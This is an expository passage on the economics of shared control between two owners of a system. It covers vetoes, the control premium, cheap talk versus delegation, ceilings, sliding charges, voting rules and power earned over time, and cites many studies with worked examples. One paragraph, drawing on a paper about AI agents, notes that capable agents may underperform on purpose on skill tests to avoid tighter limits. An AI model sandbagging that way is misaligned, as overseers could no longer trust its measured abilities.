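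For example, suppose Bob proposes changes to the system. Each change is worth 1 to each owner but also shifts an amount r from Alice to Bob. The amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 9, and only Bob knows it. Alice has a veto, so Bob offers her compensation for her consent. If she knew r, she would accept compensation of r − 1, and every change would go ahead.

Because she doesn't know r, she has to consider when Bob would be willing to pay. She can't accept less than 6, and Bob will pay 6 only if r is at least 5. In those cases r averages 7, so the payment plus her direct gain of 1 just covers her average loss. The changes with r below 5, which are half of the total, therefore fail, although each would have created a gain of 2.

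Without a veto, all the good proposals go ahead, and so do some bad ones unless the stakeholder pays the managers to drop them. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues point out that such payments give managers a reason to devise harmful proposals. Legal duties of good faith and fair dealing discourage this by making it risky for managers to demand money for not doing harm.

The effect of better information depends on whether legal duties limit extortionate demands. If they do, better information for a stakeholder raises the value of shared control but not of undivided control, so Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues expect more sharing when the parties are similarly informed. Without those limits, better information raises the value of both arrangements and does not affect which is better.

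This suggests that a veto is usually the wrong thing to give in exchange for information. Once Bob has told Alice what she needs to judge his proposals, she will block fewer good ones by mistake, so her veto will do less harm. If she had traded the veto for that information, she would have given it up just as it started to work well. This holds only if the information also tells her how his proposals would affect her. The conclusion is weaker where no court can enforce good faith, as between states.

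Sometimes Alice has only a veto to offer, and lending contracts show how she could trade part of it. Lenders usually get covenants, clauses that forbid specific acts such as selling assets or raising dividends without their consent, rather than a veto over everything a borrower does. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues cite evidence that loans with stricter covenants carry lower interest rates, so lenders accept a lower return in exchange for control. When a borrower breaks a covenant, the lender often waives the breach in return for a higher rate or a fee. Similarly, Alice could limit her veto to a few kinds of decision, or waive it for one upgrade in exchange for one dataset.

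Stakeholders lose little by giving up some vetoes. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues consider decisions that only move benefits from one stakeholder to another, such as which customer to serve first. If the manager has no stake in who benefits, the manager will choose whatever creates the most value, and giving stakeholders vetoes would only produce deadlock.

### Evidence that people overvalue control

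The calculations so far treat control as worth only what it achieves. Experiments suggest that many people also value control for its own sake, and would therefore ask for more in exchange for it than the formula gives.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz devised probably the cleanest measurement of how much people value control in 2014. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter describe and repeat the design in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020). A participant has the right to choose between two projects and to decide how much costly effort to put into the chosen one. That effort sets the project's chance of success. She can instead let a partner make both decisions, and she names the lowest effort she would accept from the partner. At exactly that effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her.

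The experimenters later show her two lotteries with the same payoffs and odds as those two outcomes, but no decision attached, and ask what sure sum she would take in place of each. If she values the delegation lottery more highly, she must have been demanding extra money to give up the decision. In an example from Buffat and colleagues, keeping control gives her a 60 per cent chance of 144 points and otherwise 64, which averages 112. Delegating gives her a 40 per cent chance of 140 and otherwise 100, which averages 116. If she cares only about her average earnings, she values the right to decide at 4 points, or 3.6 per cent of the average from keeping control.

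The actual premium was much larger. In *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, Dessein and Holden (2021) report that it averaged 17 per cent of the money at stake in a decision in the 2014 experiment, and that it grew in proportion to the stakes. The published replication by Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) closely matches the original results for individuals.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) asked whether people hand over a decision when it pays them to. One player had the right to pick one of 35 face-down cards. One card was best for that player, another was best for the partner, and the rest paid nothing. Each could spend money on a chance to see all the cards, and the partner could recommend one. Before the search, the first player could give the partner the right to choose.

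In two of the four versions, the partner's favourite card paid the first player 35 points, compared with 40 for the player's own favourite. A partner with the right to choose also had a stronger reason to search. A player interested only in money should therefore always have transferred the right to choose, but players did so only 35.5 per cent of the time in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other. Those who transferred it earned about 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively, than those who kept it.

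Pessimism about the partner does not explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked players how much effort they expected from their partners. Based on those expectations, players who kept the right would have earned more in 68 per cent of cases in the first version and 92 per cent in the second if they had given it up and then chosen their own effort sensibly. Experience helped only a little. In a separate test with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, players transferred the right 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

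Part of the reason seems to be that players dislike being overruled. After delegating, some players found the best card for themselves and then watched their partner choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than players who had found nothing, although the money was the same.

In the same experiment, between 30 and 50 per cent of the players without the right to choose made no effort to search, even though a little effort was cheap and almost always worthwhile. If co-owners behave like this, Alice may stop collecting her own information once she has given up most of her weight, which is a reason to leave her with more than the bare minimum.

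*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) describes a quiz experiment in which nobody had power over anyone else. Participants chose between a bet that paid 20 dollars if they answered a question correctly and one that paid the same if their partner answered a different question correctly. They had already estimated the chance of each answer being right, so the researchers could separate overconfidence from a preference for control. Based on those estimates, people interested only in money would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. Participants actually did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

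Participants varied widely around the average. In a 2012 draft of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler report that the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants showed a positive premium, and some preferred to depend on their partner. Adding a standard 10 or 15 per cent to the price therefore won't suit every owner.

The three experiments measure somewhat different things, and most of the participants were students playing for modest sums. But the experiments all suggest a premium despite using different methods, so the premium is probably real for many people.

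### What the premium does to the price

Suppose Alice overestimates her loss from giving up weight by 17 per cent, while Bob sees the trade correctly. With b = 0.5, the most she will give up falls from 0.26 to 0.23. This narrows the bargaining range, but most deals still go through because only those already close to the limit fail. For example, if Bob loses 0.13 by providing the information, he needs about 0.25 of weight in return, which Alice should give but now won't.

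Bob may feel the premium too, in which case he will accept less weight in exchange for the information, partly offsetting the effect. If he also overvalues weight by 17 per cent and loses 0.1 by providing the information, the least he will accept falls from 0.07 to 0.06. The range then moves toward smaller concessions and narrows only slightly. However, the experiments mostly measured people who already held a right, and do not establish that people who receive one value it as highly.

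A fixed premium would hinder trade more than a proportional one. If Alice attaches a flat value to having the final say, she may refuse to give up a veto for anything Bob would offer, yet still trade small amounts of weight. This is another reason to begin with weights and domains.

### Companies and states

The people who negotiate for companies personally care about being overruled. Dessein and Holden model an organisation whose managers get a private benefit from making decisions themselves. Such managers may keep control of a decision even when their subordinates know more about it.

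Hoarding of control tends to be worst at the top. In one of Dessein and Holden's examples, a university president must decide whether to leave an appointment to a dean, who may in turn leave it to the head of a department. The dean knows that the head is well informed. But the dean may not be, and may then pass the decision to the head, who cares mainly about the department. The president therefore has less reason to delegate than the dean does, so a weaker taste for power is enough to stop the president from delegating. Dessein and Holden conclude that it can be better to remove a layer of management than to rely on it to delegate. For co-owners, this suggests that an executive who would personally lose authority should not have the final say on whether to trade it.

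Group decisions may reduce the premium, but only if the group works well. When Buffat and colleagues had pairs decide together, the pairs put the same average value on decision rights as individuals did. Pairs that communicated well and agreed easily often had a premium indistinguishable from zero, while pairs in conflict had about twice the premium of individuals. The researchers sorted the pairs partly by their answers to a questionnaire after the experiment, rather than assigning them to agree or quarrel, so conflict may not have caused the larger premium. Results from pairs in a laboratory also may not apply to a board of directors. Still, a premium seems more likely in a company whose directors are divided, or whose founder conducts the talks, than in one with a settled process.

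The experiments are much weaker evidence about states. A government may refuse to give up a veto because no court would protect it afterwards, and outsiders can't distinguish this from an irrational attachment to control. An estimate of a state's price should therefore account for that risk before adding a psychological premium. Some premium is plausible, since officials who would lose authority have the same personal motive to refuse as managers do, but there is no good basis for estimating its size.

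## Choosing between advice and handing over the decision

Suppose Bob now gets t from his engineers' judgment instead of his meters, so Alice can't check it and has to expect him to exaggerate. She can keep her say in the decision, treat his number as advice, and discount it. Or she can let him set the reserve himself. He then has nobody to mislead, but he will choose the level that suits his own customers.

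### What advice can convey

Economists call such advice cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides want different things and both know it. They found that the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

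Suppose b = 0.1 and Alice decides alone. If she believed any exact number Bob gave her, he would add 0.1 to it. But suppose he can say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". Alice then sets a reserve of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When t is exactly 0.3, Bob wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which she picks. For any lower t he prefers 0.15, and for any higher t he prefers 0.65. He therefore tells the truth, because falsely saying "high" would raise the reserve too far. The "high" range is wider because he is tempted to exaggerate upward.

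In a shared system, the temptation depends on the weights. With t known, the system's choice falls short of Bob's ideal by w times b. Lowering Alice's weight therefore also lowers Bob's reason to exaggerate. The number of ranges he can credibly distinguish, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)wb is less than 1. The average squared error that remains in the system's estimate of t is

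1/(12N²) + (wb)²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the error from N ranges of equal width, and the second is the extra error from unequal widths. The compromise adds (1 − w)²b² to Alice's total loss and w²b² to Bob's. The table gives the results for b = 0.1.

| Alice's weight | Ranges Bob can distinguish | Alice's average loss | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
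| 0.25 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 0 | No limit | 0.010 | 0 |

Alice does better at every step down. When the information could be checked, giving up weight was a loss she accepted in return for something else. Here, giving up weight makes Bob's information usable, so she should do it even if he asks for nothing.

Handing over the decision entirely is best for Alice in this case. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker prefers delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. This is because, when b is small, Alice loses roughly b/3 if she makes the decision herself on Bob's advice, but only b² if she hands it over. At b = 0.01, that is 0.0033 against 0.0001.

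Once b exceeds one-sixth, Alice does better to keep some weight than to hand over the decision completely. At b = 0.2, she loses 0.040 if she gives up all her weight and 0.038 if she keeps a weight of about 0.27. This matches another of Dessein's results, that it is sometimes best to give the decision to an intermediary. A shared system with a weight between 0 and 1 is such an intermediary, since its ideal lies between the two owners' ideals.

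A difference as small as 0.002 shouldn't decide the matter, because the formula assumes that advice works as well as it can. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores the advice and the adviser says nothing useful. Neither can escape it alone, because Alice has no reason to listen to careless reports and Bob has no reason to take care over reports that she ignores. In that paper's model, delegation has only one equilibrium, so Alice and Bob can't get stuck in a worse one. This is a good reason to hand over the decision when the calculated losses are close.

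### When lowering the weight no longer helps

Now take b = 0.5 and equal weights, the case in which Alice could profitably give up as much as 0.26 of weight for checkable information. The gap between Bob's ideal and the system's choice is 0.25. With a gap that large, he can't credibly distinguish even two ranges, so each owner loses 0.146, the same as if he had said nothing.

If Alice's weight falls below 0.5, Bob can distinguish "low" from "high", but her loss becomes

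1/48 + 0.25(w² + (1 − w)²)

This expression is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 0.146, so any cut in her weight makes her worse off. Bob can distinguish three ranges only if her weight is below one-sixth, where her loss from the compromise alone exceeds 0.17. The trade that worked for checkable information therefore fails here, at least if the owners transfer only weight.

Alice and Bob can still reduce their combined loss. At a weight of 0.4, Alice's loss rises by only 0.005 while Bob's falls by 0.045. They need some other way to share that gain.

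### Handing over the decision within limits

Alice could let Bob decide, but only within a set of permitted choices. Bengt Holmström began the formal study of such limits. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set for a decision-maker who faces an informed but biased expert and can't use payments. When the two are sufficiently aligned, the best set is an interval. Bob always wants more reserve than Alice does, so she only needs to set a maximum.

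*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents whose aims and abilities their users don't know. Several of its examples use the same squared losses and evenly spread t as the two electricity companies, so its formulas also fit Alice and Bob. If Alice starts with full control, her best ceiling on Bob's choice is 1 − b for any b below one half, and her loss is b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.1, she should let Bob choose anything up to 0.9. She loses 0.0087, compared with 0.010 if he has no ceiling. The ceiling binds only when t is above 0.8, where Bob would otherwise ask for nearly as much as the system could ever need, or more.

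A ceiling also rescues the trade at b = 0.5. From equal weights, each owner loses 0.146 without one. These are their losses if Bob sets the reserve subject to a ceiling:

| Ceiling on Bob's choice | Alice's average loss | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| 0.80 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| 0.90 | 0.142 | 0.072 |

All three rows are better for both owners than equal weights. A lower weight moves the system toward Bob's ideal every day, while a ceiling gives him what he wants when t is low and limits him when t is high. The ceiling is also easy to enforce, because Alice can check that the reserve never went above 0.80 even though she can't check t.

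A shared system has an advantage over a human decision-maker because its owners can fix in advance how it will respond to advice. They can write a rule such as "set whatever Bob asks for, up to 0.80" and require both owners' signatures to change it. The listener in the cheap-talk model can't make such a commitment, so she always does what seems best once she has heard the advice.

Alice may not know exactly how far Bob's interests differ from hers. Under the formula in Bergemann and colleagues, the best common ceiling is then one minus the square root of the average of b². If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the ceiling should be about 0.78, slightly lower than the 0.80 she would choose if b were 0.2 for certain, because large conflicts do disproportionate damage.

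Alice could also let Bob earn a higher ceiling by passing tests of skill. Bergemann and colleagues show that, because agents can hide skill but not fake it, a test is useful if the more capable agents are also less biased. If the more capable agents are more biased, Alice would want to give them lower ceilings, and they would underperform on purpose to avoid that. In that case, the best she can do is set one ceiling for everyone and skip the test.

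### Who should police the limits

Owners often want someone else, such as a jointly appointed manager, to supervise such an arrangement. Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of authority for an overseer who can see the bias of the party that acts but doesn't know t. The overseer can approve or reject that party outright, choose which actions to permit, or set its rewards. With b = 0.3 and an overseer who wants exactly what Alice wants, Alice's loss is 0.083 under approval, 0.054 under permissions and zero under rewards.

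The order can reverse if the overseer is biased. Suppose the acting party has no bias but the overseer wants 0.3 more reserve than Alice does. An overseer limited to approval would let the acting party proceed, and Alice would lose nothing. An overseer who can set rewards would use them to raise the reserve by 0.3, and Alice would lose 0.09. Owners should therefore give a manager whose loyalties they doubt little more than the power to approve.

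Alice may prefer to keep a veto over Bob's choices instead of fixing a ceiling. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. If Alice can veto each proposal, she will use it to infer what she can about t, and Bob will shape it with that in mind, as he would shape advice. A ceiling fixed beforehand avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what she infers.

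If Alice holds a veto, Bob may have to guess what she would accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) compares two approaches for a proposer in that position. He can ask the veto holder what she wants and then make a single proposal, or he can offer a range of options and let her pick. Under the paper's conditions, the best range leaves both sides better off than any outcome of asking first. The proposer concedes more when he offers a range, since a veto holder who wants a large change can still choose it. But when the best set of options isn't a range, some veto holders would do better if the proposer asked first.

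### Paying money as well

If the owners can pay each other, Bob could buy full control of the decision. With b = 0.5, this would cut his loss from 0.146 to zero and raise Alice's from 0.146 to 0.25. A payment equivalent to 0.125 would leave each of them about 0.02 better off. Foerster and Habermacher study such payments between a headquarters and an expert in a subsidiary, and find that the payments can make delegation acceptable where it raises the joint payoff.

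A sliding charge does much better. The weights stay equal and the system treats Bob's report as accurate, but he pays Alice 0.5 for each unit by which the report exceeds one half. If he reports less than one half, she pays him at the same rate. Exaggerating would move the reserve toward his ideal, but the extra charge just outweighs the benefit, so he does best to report t exactly. The payments average zero, and each owner loses 0.0625, the same as if Alice could check the information. The next table compares the options for b = 0.5.

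| Arrangement | Alice's average loss | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, advice only | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Alice's weight cut to 0.4, advice only | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| Bob decides, with a ceiling of 0.80 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Bob decides everything and pays Alice 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Equal weights with a sliding charge | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The charge leaves each owner better off than an uninformed system would at every value of t except one half, where they break even, so Bob would agree to it even after learning t. The charge corresponds to the reward-setting regime in Bergemann and colleagues, where a reward that falls steadily as the action rises cancels the agent's bias. An AI agent's rewards cost its designer nothing, but companies have to pay in real money, so the charge has to run in both directions.

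Exact reports are very expensive if Alice can pay Bob but never charge him. Suppose she decides alone and b is only 0.1. She must then pay him 0.2(1 − t), which averages 0.1. That is ten times what she would lose by handing him the decision, and more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring him. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a similar conclusion in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (2008). In their model, the decision-maker can pay enough to align the expert's interests fully with her own, but she always does better to pay for alignment over only part of the range and accept a conflict over the rest.

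The sliding charge requires knowing b, though a small error does little harm. If Alice underestimates b by 0.1, Bob overstates t by about 0.05. A more serious problem is that some owners can't or won't put a price on the losses, which is likely when they are governments and the losses are not commercial. Those owners would have to rely on a ceiling, or on later rewards in the form of control over other decisions.

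### When advice is the better choice

The case for handing over the decision assumes that Bob already knows t and that Alice knows his bias. Advice can be better if either assumption is false.

In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2018), the expert chooses what to learn. The best action for the decision-maker and the best action for the expert are separate unknowns, equally variable and positively correlated. The expert can study either or both at no cost, and the decision-maker sees what the expert studies but not what he finds.

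If she delegates, the expert learns everything about his own best action and takes it. With a correlation of 0.8, this removes 60 per cent of the loss she would suffer from an uninformed decision, but with a correlation below 0.5 it leaves her worse off than if nobody had learned anything. If she keeps the decision, she will discount the advice of an expert who has studied only his own interests. He can avoid this by studying what matters to her and staying partly ignorant of what would suit him. His advice is then credible because he doesn't know enough to slant it. Deimen and Szalay identify conditions under which such advice always beats delegation. These conditions hold when extreme disagreements are fairly likely, because slanted advice would be least effective then.

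The result depends on the decision-maker seeing what the adviser chooses to research. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose client can see which files he requests, and they note that advice would perform badly if he could study his own interests in secret. A shared AI system could meet this requirement by logging every query Bob's engineers made, so that Alice could see whether they were modelling demand across the region or only the cost of blackouts to Bob's customers.

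The model also leaves out effort. In the card experiment by Fehr and colleagues, a partner with the right to choose had more reason to search. This favors giving Bob the decision if the main worry is that he won't look for information. If the worry is that he will find out the wrong things, advice under open research is probably better.

Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extend the cheap-talk model to an expert whose bias the decision-maker doesn't know. They find that, contrary to Dessein's result, she may then prefer advice to delegation. Advice can also work better through a go-between. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs the junior's reports in a way that makes it easier for the junior to be truthful, and for some degrees of conflict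 the minister then does better with advice than with delegation. In the electricity example, the go-between would be someone who wants a smaller reserve than Alice does. Such a person may be hard to find, and both owners would need to know the go-between's bias.

### How people use advice and limits

Laboratory evidence suggests that advice conveys more than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager chose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each 80. The researchers varied the chance of this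 conflict from 25 to 60 per cent.

Managers could ask for advice and decide for themselves, or delegate and rule out some of the projects. They kept the decision in 63 to 71 per cent of cases, with no significant trend as conflict became more likely. When the researchers required them to delegate, they set limits much as the theory recommends, allowing an average of 2.6 of the three projects when conflict was least likely and 1.7 when it was most likely. Being able to set limits seems to have made managers more willing to delegate, because those who could only delegate completely or not at all delegated in 15 per cent of cases when the chance of conflict was 40 per cent, and in 6 per cent when it was 60 per cent.

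Workers were mostly truthful when interests matched. In the conflict situation, they admitted it only 2 to 12 per cent of the time and otherwise usually pretended to be in one of the other situations. Messages remained informative even when conflict was most likely, although theory predicted that they would then carry no information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to explain this, since they make it worthwhile for strategic workers to tell the truth when interests match.

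More informative advice did not always lead to better decisions. When conflict was most likely, managers earned less from using the worker's knowledge, whether through advice or delegation, than they would have by always picking the same safe project. Advice paid significantly more than delegation only at the middle level of conflict. Alice can therefore expect more honesty than the cheap-talk formula allows, but probably not when she and Bob disagree most.

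In the electricity example, Bob always wants a larger reserve than Alice, but the workers in the experiment usually wanted what their managers wanted. The experiment's results are therefore more relevant to co-owners whose interests conflict only occasionally.

### Voting rules and honest discussion

With three or more owners, the voting rule affects what they tell each other before they vote. Unanimity lets every owner block a bad decision, but it can make honest discussion harder than majority rule does. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that unanimity supports fully honest discussion only if everyone knows that all members always want the same thing. Majority rule can support such discussion under weaker conditions, provided that members are unsure of each other's preferences.

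For example, Alice, Bob and a third owner, Carol, are deciding whether to release a new version of their system, and each has privately run one safety test. Each owner is either eager, and favours release if at least one test went well, or cautious, and favours it only if all three did. Nobody knows which kind the others are. Before voting, each owner says how their test went.

Suppose Bob is eager and his test went badly. Under unanimity, he loses nothing by claiming that it went well. If the other two tests also went badly, he can still vote no and stop the release. If they went well, Bob wants the release, and his lie may win over a cautious owner who would otherwise have blocked it. The others therefore should not believe him when he reports a good result.

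Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire on an eager owner with a bad result. If the other two tests also went badly and both other owners are eager, his false report leads them to vote for release, and they outvote him. He has to weigh this risk against the chance that both are cautious, their tests went well, and his lie persuades them to vote for release. If the tests usually agree, his bad result makes the first case more likely, and he does better to tell the truth. A cautious owner with a good result faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to report it as bad.

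Owners can still require unanimity for decisions that could ruin one of them, but then they shouldn't rely on discussion to bring out bad news. They could require everyone to hand over the test records, where these can be checked, or have each owner commit in advance to a rule for what to disclose.

### Passing votes to better-informed owners

Owners who vote can also hand over the decision in part, by passing their votes to whoever knows most. Political theorists call this system liquid democracy. It looks attractive when the owners agree on the aim and differ only in what they know, but when an owner passes on a vote, the group loses the information that owner would have used to cast it.

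Suppose Bob is right 80 per cent of the time, and Alice and Carol are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently. A majority vote of the three is right 82.6 per cent of the time. If Alice gives her vote to Bob, he holds two of the three votes, and the group is right only 80 per cent of the time. If Alice and Carol were each right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 74.4 per cent of the time, and they should let Bob decide. Voting is better than letting Bob decide when Alice and Carol are each right more than two-thirds of the time, so an owner can know clearly less than Bob and still do better to vote.

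People seem to delegate their votes too readily. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Liquid Democracy* with an experiment designed for the laboratory and an online task in which people judged ambiguous images. In both, participants delegated more often than was good for the group, and the groups did worse than when everyone voted or when less certain members could abstain but not delegate.

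This seems to conflict with the experiments on the value of control, in which people kept decisions they should have given away. The results probably differ because the voters all wanted the same outcome, so nobody risked being overruled by someone with other aims. Owners may therefore delegate too little to partners with different interests and too much to partners with the same interests. When owners share the same interests, letting an uninformed owner abstain on a particular question is safer than letting one owner collect the others' votes.

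### A rule of choice

The choice depends mostly on how the conflict of interest compares with Alice's uncertainty, which she can measure by the typical error of her best guess without Bob. In the electricity example, that error is about 0.29. The thresholds below come from that example and would change under other assumptions, but their order should hold more widely.

1. If the owners can pay each other and know roughly how far their interests differ, they should keep their weights and attach a sliding charge to Bob's reports.
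2. If they can't use money and the conflict is less than about half of Alice's typical error, she should hand Bob the decision, with a ceiling that rarely binds.
3. If the conflict is larger, she should hand it over only with a ceiling tight enough to bind often. If she already has full control and the conflict exceeds about 1.7 times her typical error, she should decide by herself.
4. She should ask for advice instead if Bob has yet to choose what to study and she can watch him choose, or if she has little idea which way he leans.

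If t becomes known after the event, as the reserve that was really needed often would, the owners can look for signs that they chose wrongly:

- Bob's reports fall into a few broad categories, and the errors that follow are large but in no consistent direction. The owners are relying on advice where they should probably hand over the decision.
- Bob hits his ceiling more often than he should. With b = 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9, he should reach it on about 20 per cent of days. If he reaches it on 40 per cent, b is closer to 0.3, and the ceiling should come down to about 0.7.
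- The reserve exceeds what was needed by a margin that grows over time. Bob's interests are moving away from Alice's, and terms that suited both owners at the start no longer do.
- Bob's engineers request more and more data about his own customers and less about the region. He is learning what suits him, so Alice should take back the decision and ask for advice.
- Every owner reports good results in discussion and then somebody vetoes the release. The unanimity rule is probably discouraging them from sharing bad news.

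## Paying with future control and making the promise hold

Alice and Bob's system sets a reserve every day, so Alice can reward Bob for an honest report today by giving him more say later. Guo and Horner describe linking current and future decisions in this way as the only way to get people to tell the truth when money is unavailable. It works only if Bob believes he will get the additional say.

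### How a record earns or loses power

*Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies a principal who has formal authority over projects and a biased agent who alone knows which projects are available. They interact indefinitely, and no money changes hands.

Suppose Alice has the final say over upgrades to the shared system, and only Bob's engineers know which upgrades are possible. Bob's favourite upgrade is always possible, and Alice's is possible half the time. Each favourite is worth 10 to the owner who prefers it and 6 to the other, while leaving the system alone is worth 0 to both. Alice would like Bob to propose her favourite whenever it is possible and his own otherwise, which would give each of them an average of 8. But he can always claim that hers is impossible. If she approves whatever he proposes, he will always propose his own favourite, so he gets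 10 and she gets 6. If she approves only her own favourite, she averages 5 and he averages 3.

The best arrangement tracks v, the average payoff Bob can expect from now on. Suppose both owners weight each decision 0.9 times as heavily as the one before. Then v becomes (v − 0.6)/0.9 after Bob proposes Alice's favourite and (v − 1)/0.9 after he proposes his own. The 0.6 and the 1 are what he has just received, scaled by the one-tenth share that a single decision has in the average. Dividing by 0.9 compensates him for waiting. Bob gains nothing by hiding Alice's favourite, because proposing his own instead lowers v by exactly enough to cancel the benefit.

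Bob's account starts at 8. One cooperative proposal raises it to 8.22, and one selfish proposal lowers it to 7.78. The changes compound, so six cooperative proposals in a row bring it to 9.76. Bob can never average more than 10, which he gets by having his own way forever. Alice therefore rewards him with a lottery in which he either wins permanent power or carries on as before with an account of 9.6. Seven selfish proposals in a row bring the account below 6 and trigger a different lottery. This one may leave Bob with an account of 3, in which case Alice approves only her own favourite from then on.

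Li and colleagues prove that the best arrangement begins with this cooperative phase and that the phase is certain to end. After that, the agent permanently has free rein, a restricted choice or no discretion. With the numbers above, only the first two outcomes are possible.

### Why the wrong party can keep power for good

Both endings are worse for Alice than the cooperative phase, since she averages 8 during it and 6 or 5 afterwards. She accepts them because the promise of a free choice later gives Bob a reason to cooperate every day until she has to keep it, whereas giving him that choice now would not encourage any further cooperation. If he expected her to break the promise, he would propose only his own upgrades from the start.

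Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) applies the result to the American retailer Sears. The mail-order catalogue once produced a huge part of Sears's revenue, and the catalogue division gained power year after year until the leadership could not overrule it. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, but Sears kept printing it. The case illustrates the model but does not test it, since a company can also keep a failing division out of habit or sentiment.

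Bob can lose his say through bad luck even if he proposes Alice's favourite whenever it is possible, because she can't tell a selfish proposal from an honest one made when her favourite was impossible. Li and colleagues use the model to explain why similar firms come to be organised differently, even when the difference keeps hurting one of them, and why established firms can miss new opportunities that everyone can see.

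The model assumes that each project needs both parties' cooperation. If Alice overrules Bob after he has earned free rein, he stops cooperating and she gets 0 instead of 6. An AI system could remove this protection. Once it can find and carry out upgrades without Bob's engineers, Alice loses little by breaking her word.

The payoffs in the basic model also never change, but an AI system and the knowledge needed to run it can change within months. A long but fixed term of control therefore seems wiser for most co-owners than a permanent grant. It is a weaker reward, but it limits the damage if Bob's knowledge goes out of date. A third owner would also give Alice more to bargain with. In a model by Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024), a principal first tries to keep the less friendly of two rivals out of power. Once that rival gains power anyway, she offers him more of it in return for moderate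 policies, and uses his moderation to pull the friendlier rival's policies toward her own.

### Rationing claims of strong interest

A budget avoids permanent transfers of power. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) group many similar decisions together and ration the claims each party may make about them.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about ten decisions. Each decision is equally likely to matter a lot or a little to each owner. Winning it is worth 2 points to an owner who cares a lot and 1 point to an owner who cares a little. The system should side with whoever cares more and toss a coin when they care equally. If it asks them how much they care, both always say they care a lot, so a coin toss settles every decision and each owner averages 7.5 points in total. If both answered honestly, each would average 8.75.

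Now suppose each owner must claim a strong interest exactly five times. A claim raises the owner's chance of winning a decision by one half, whatever the other owner claims. Bob therefore does best to use his claims on decisions where winning is worth 2. If he lied about a minor decision, he would have one fewer claim for a major one.

Each owner must claim a strong interest in exactly half of the decisions. Out of ten decisions, exactly five really matter to Bob only about a quarter of the time. If eight matter, he has to describe three of them as minor, and if two matter, he has to exaggerate three others. The table shows how this problem shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

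| Number of decisions | Average share that an owner must misreport | Share of the possible gain that the owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 12% | 75% |
| 100 | 4% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 97% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove the general result for any target rule that is Pareto-optimal before the parties learn their own preferences. As the number of decisions, K, grows, the share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and the payoffs in every equilibrium approach those of the target rule. In a *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosened one bound in the argument and confirmed that the theorem holds.

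Even a long series of decisions can go badly for one owner. Jackson and Sonnenschein imagine a seller who happens to value her goods highly in all 500 linked bargains and would lose by taking part. They let each party reject the whole package after seeing the result. The parties can't reject single decisions, because someone could then lie selectively and opt out wherever the lie backfired.

Decisions spread over time are harder to link. If Bob counts each decision 0.9 times as heavily as the one before, he would rather win a minor decision now than a major one seven decisions later, so he will use his claims too early. The budget of claims also has to match how often decisions are important to the owners. If a crisis makes every decision important to Bob for a year, a budget of five claims per ten decisions will keep him from claiming half of them.

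The theorem is about how much each party cares, whereas Alice mainly wants to know facts that matter to both parties. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in that case, but that some settings also have equilibria that are far from truthful.

The same idea can still help with facts. Suppose the electricity system sets reserves in ten districts at once, each with an independent value of t that only Bob knows. He can't give numbers, but he can rank the districts from lowest need to highest. The system uses 1/11 as the value of t for the lowest district, 2/11 for the next, and so on, and then adds its usual compromise. Bob would like a larger reserve everywhere, but he can't express that in a ranking. Putting two districts in the wrong order would only move reserve from the one that needs it more to the one that needs it less.

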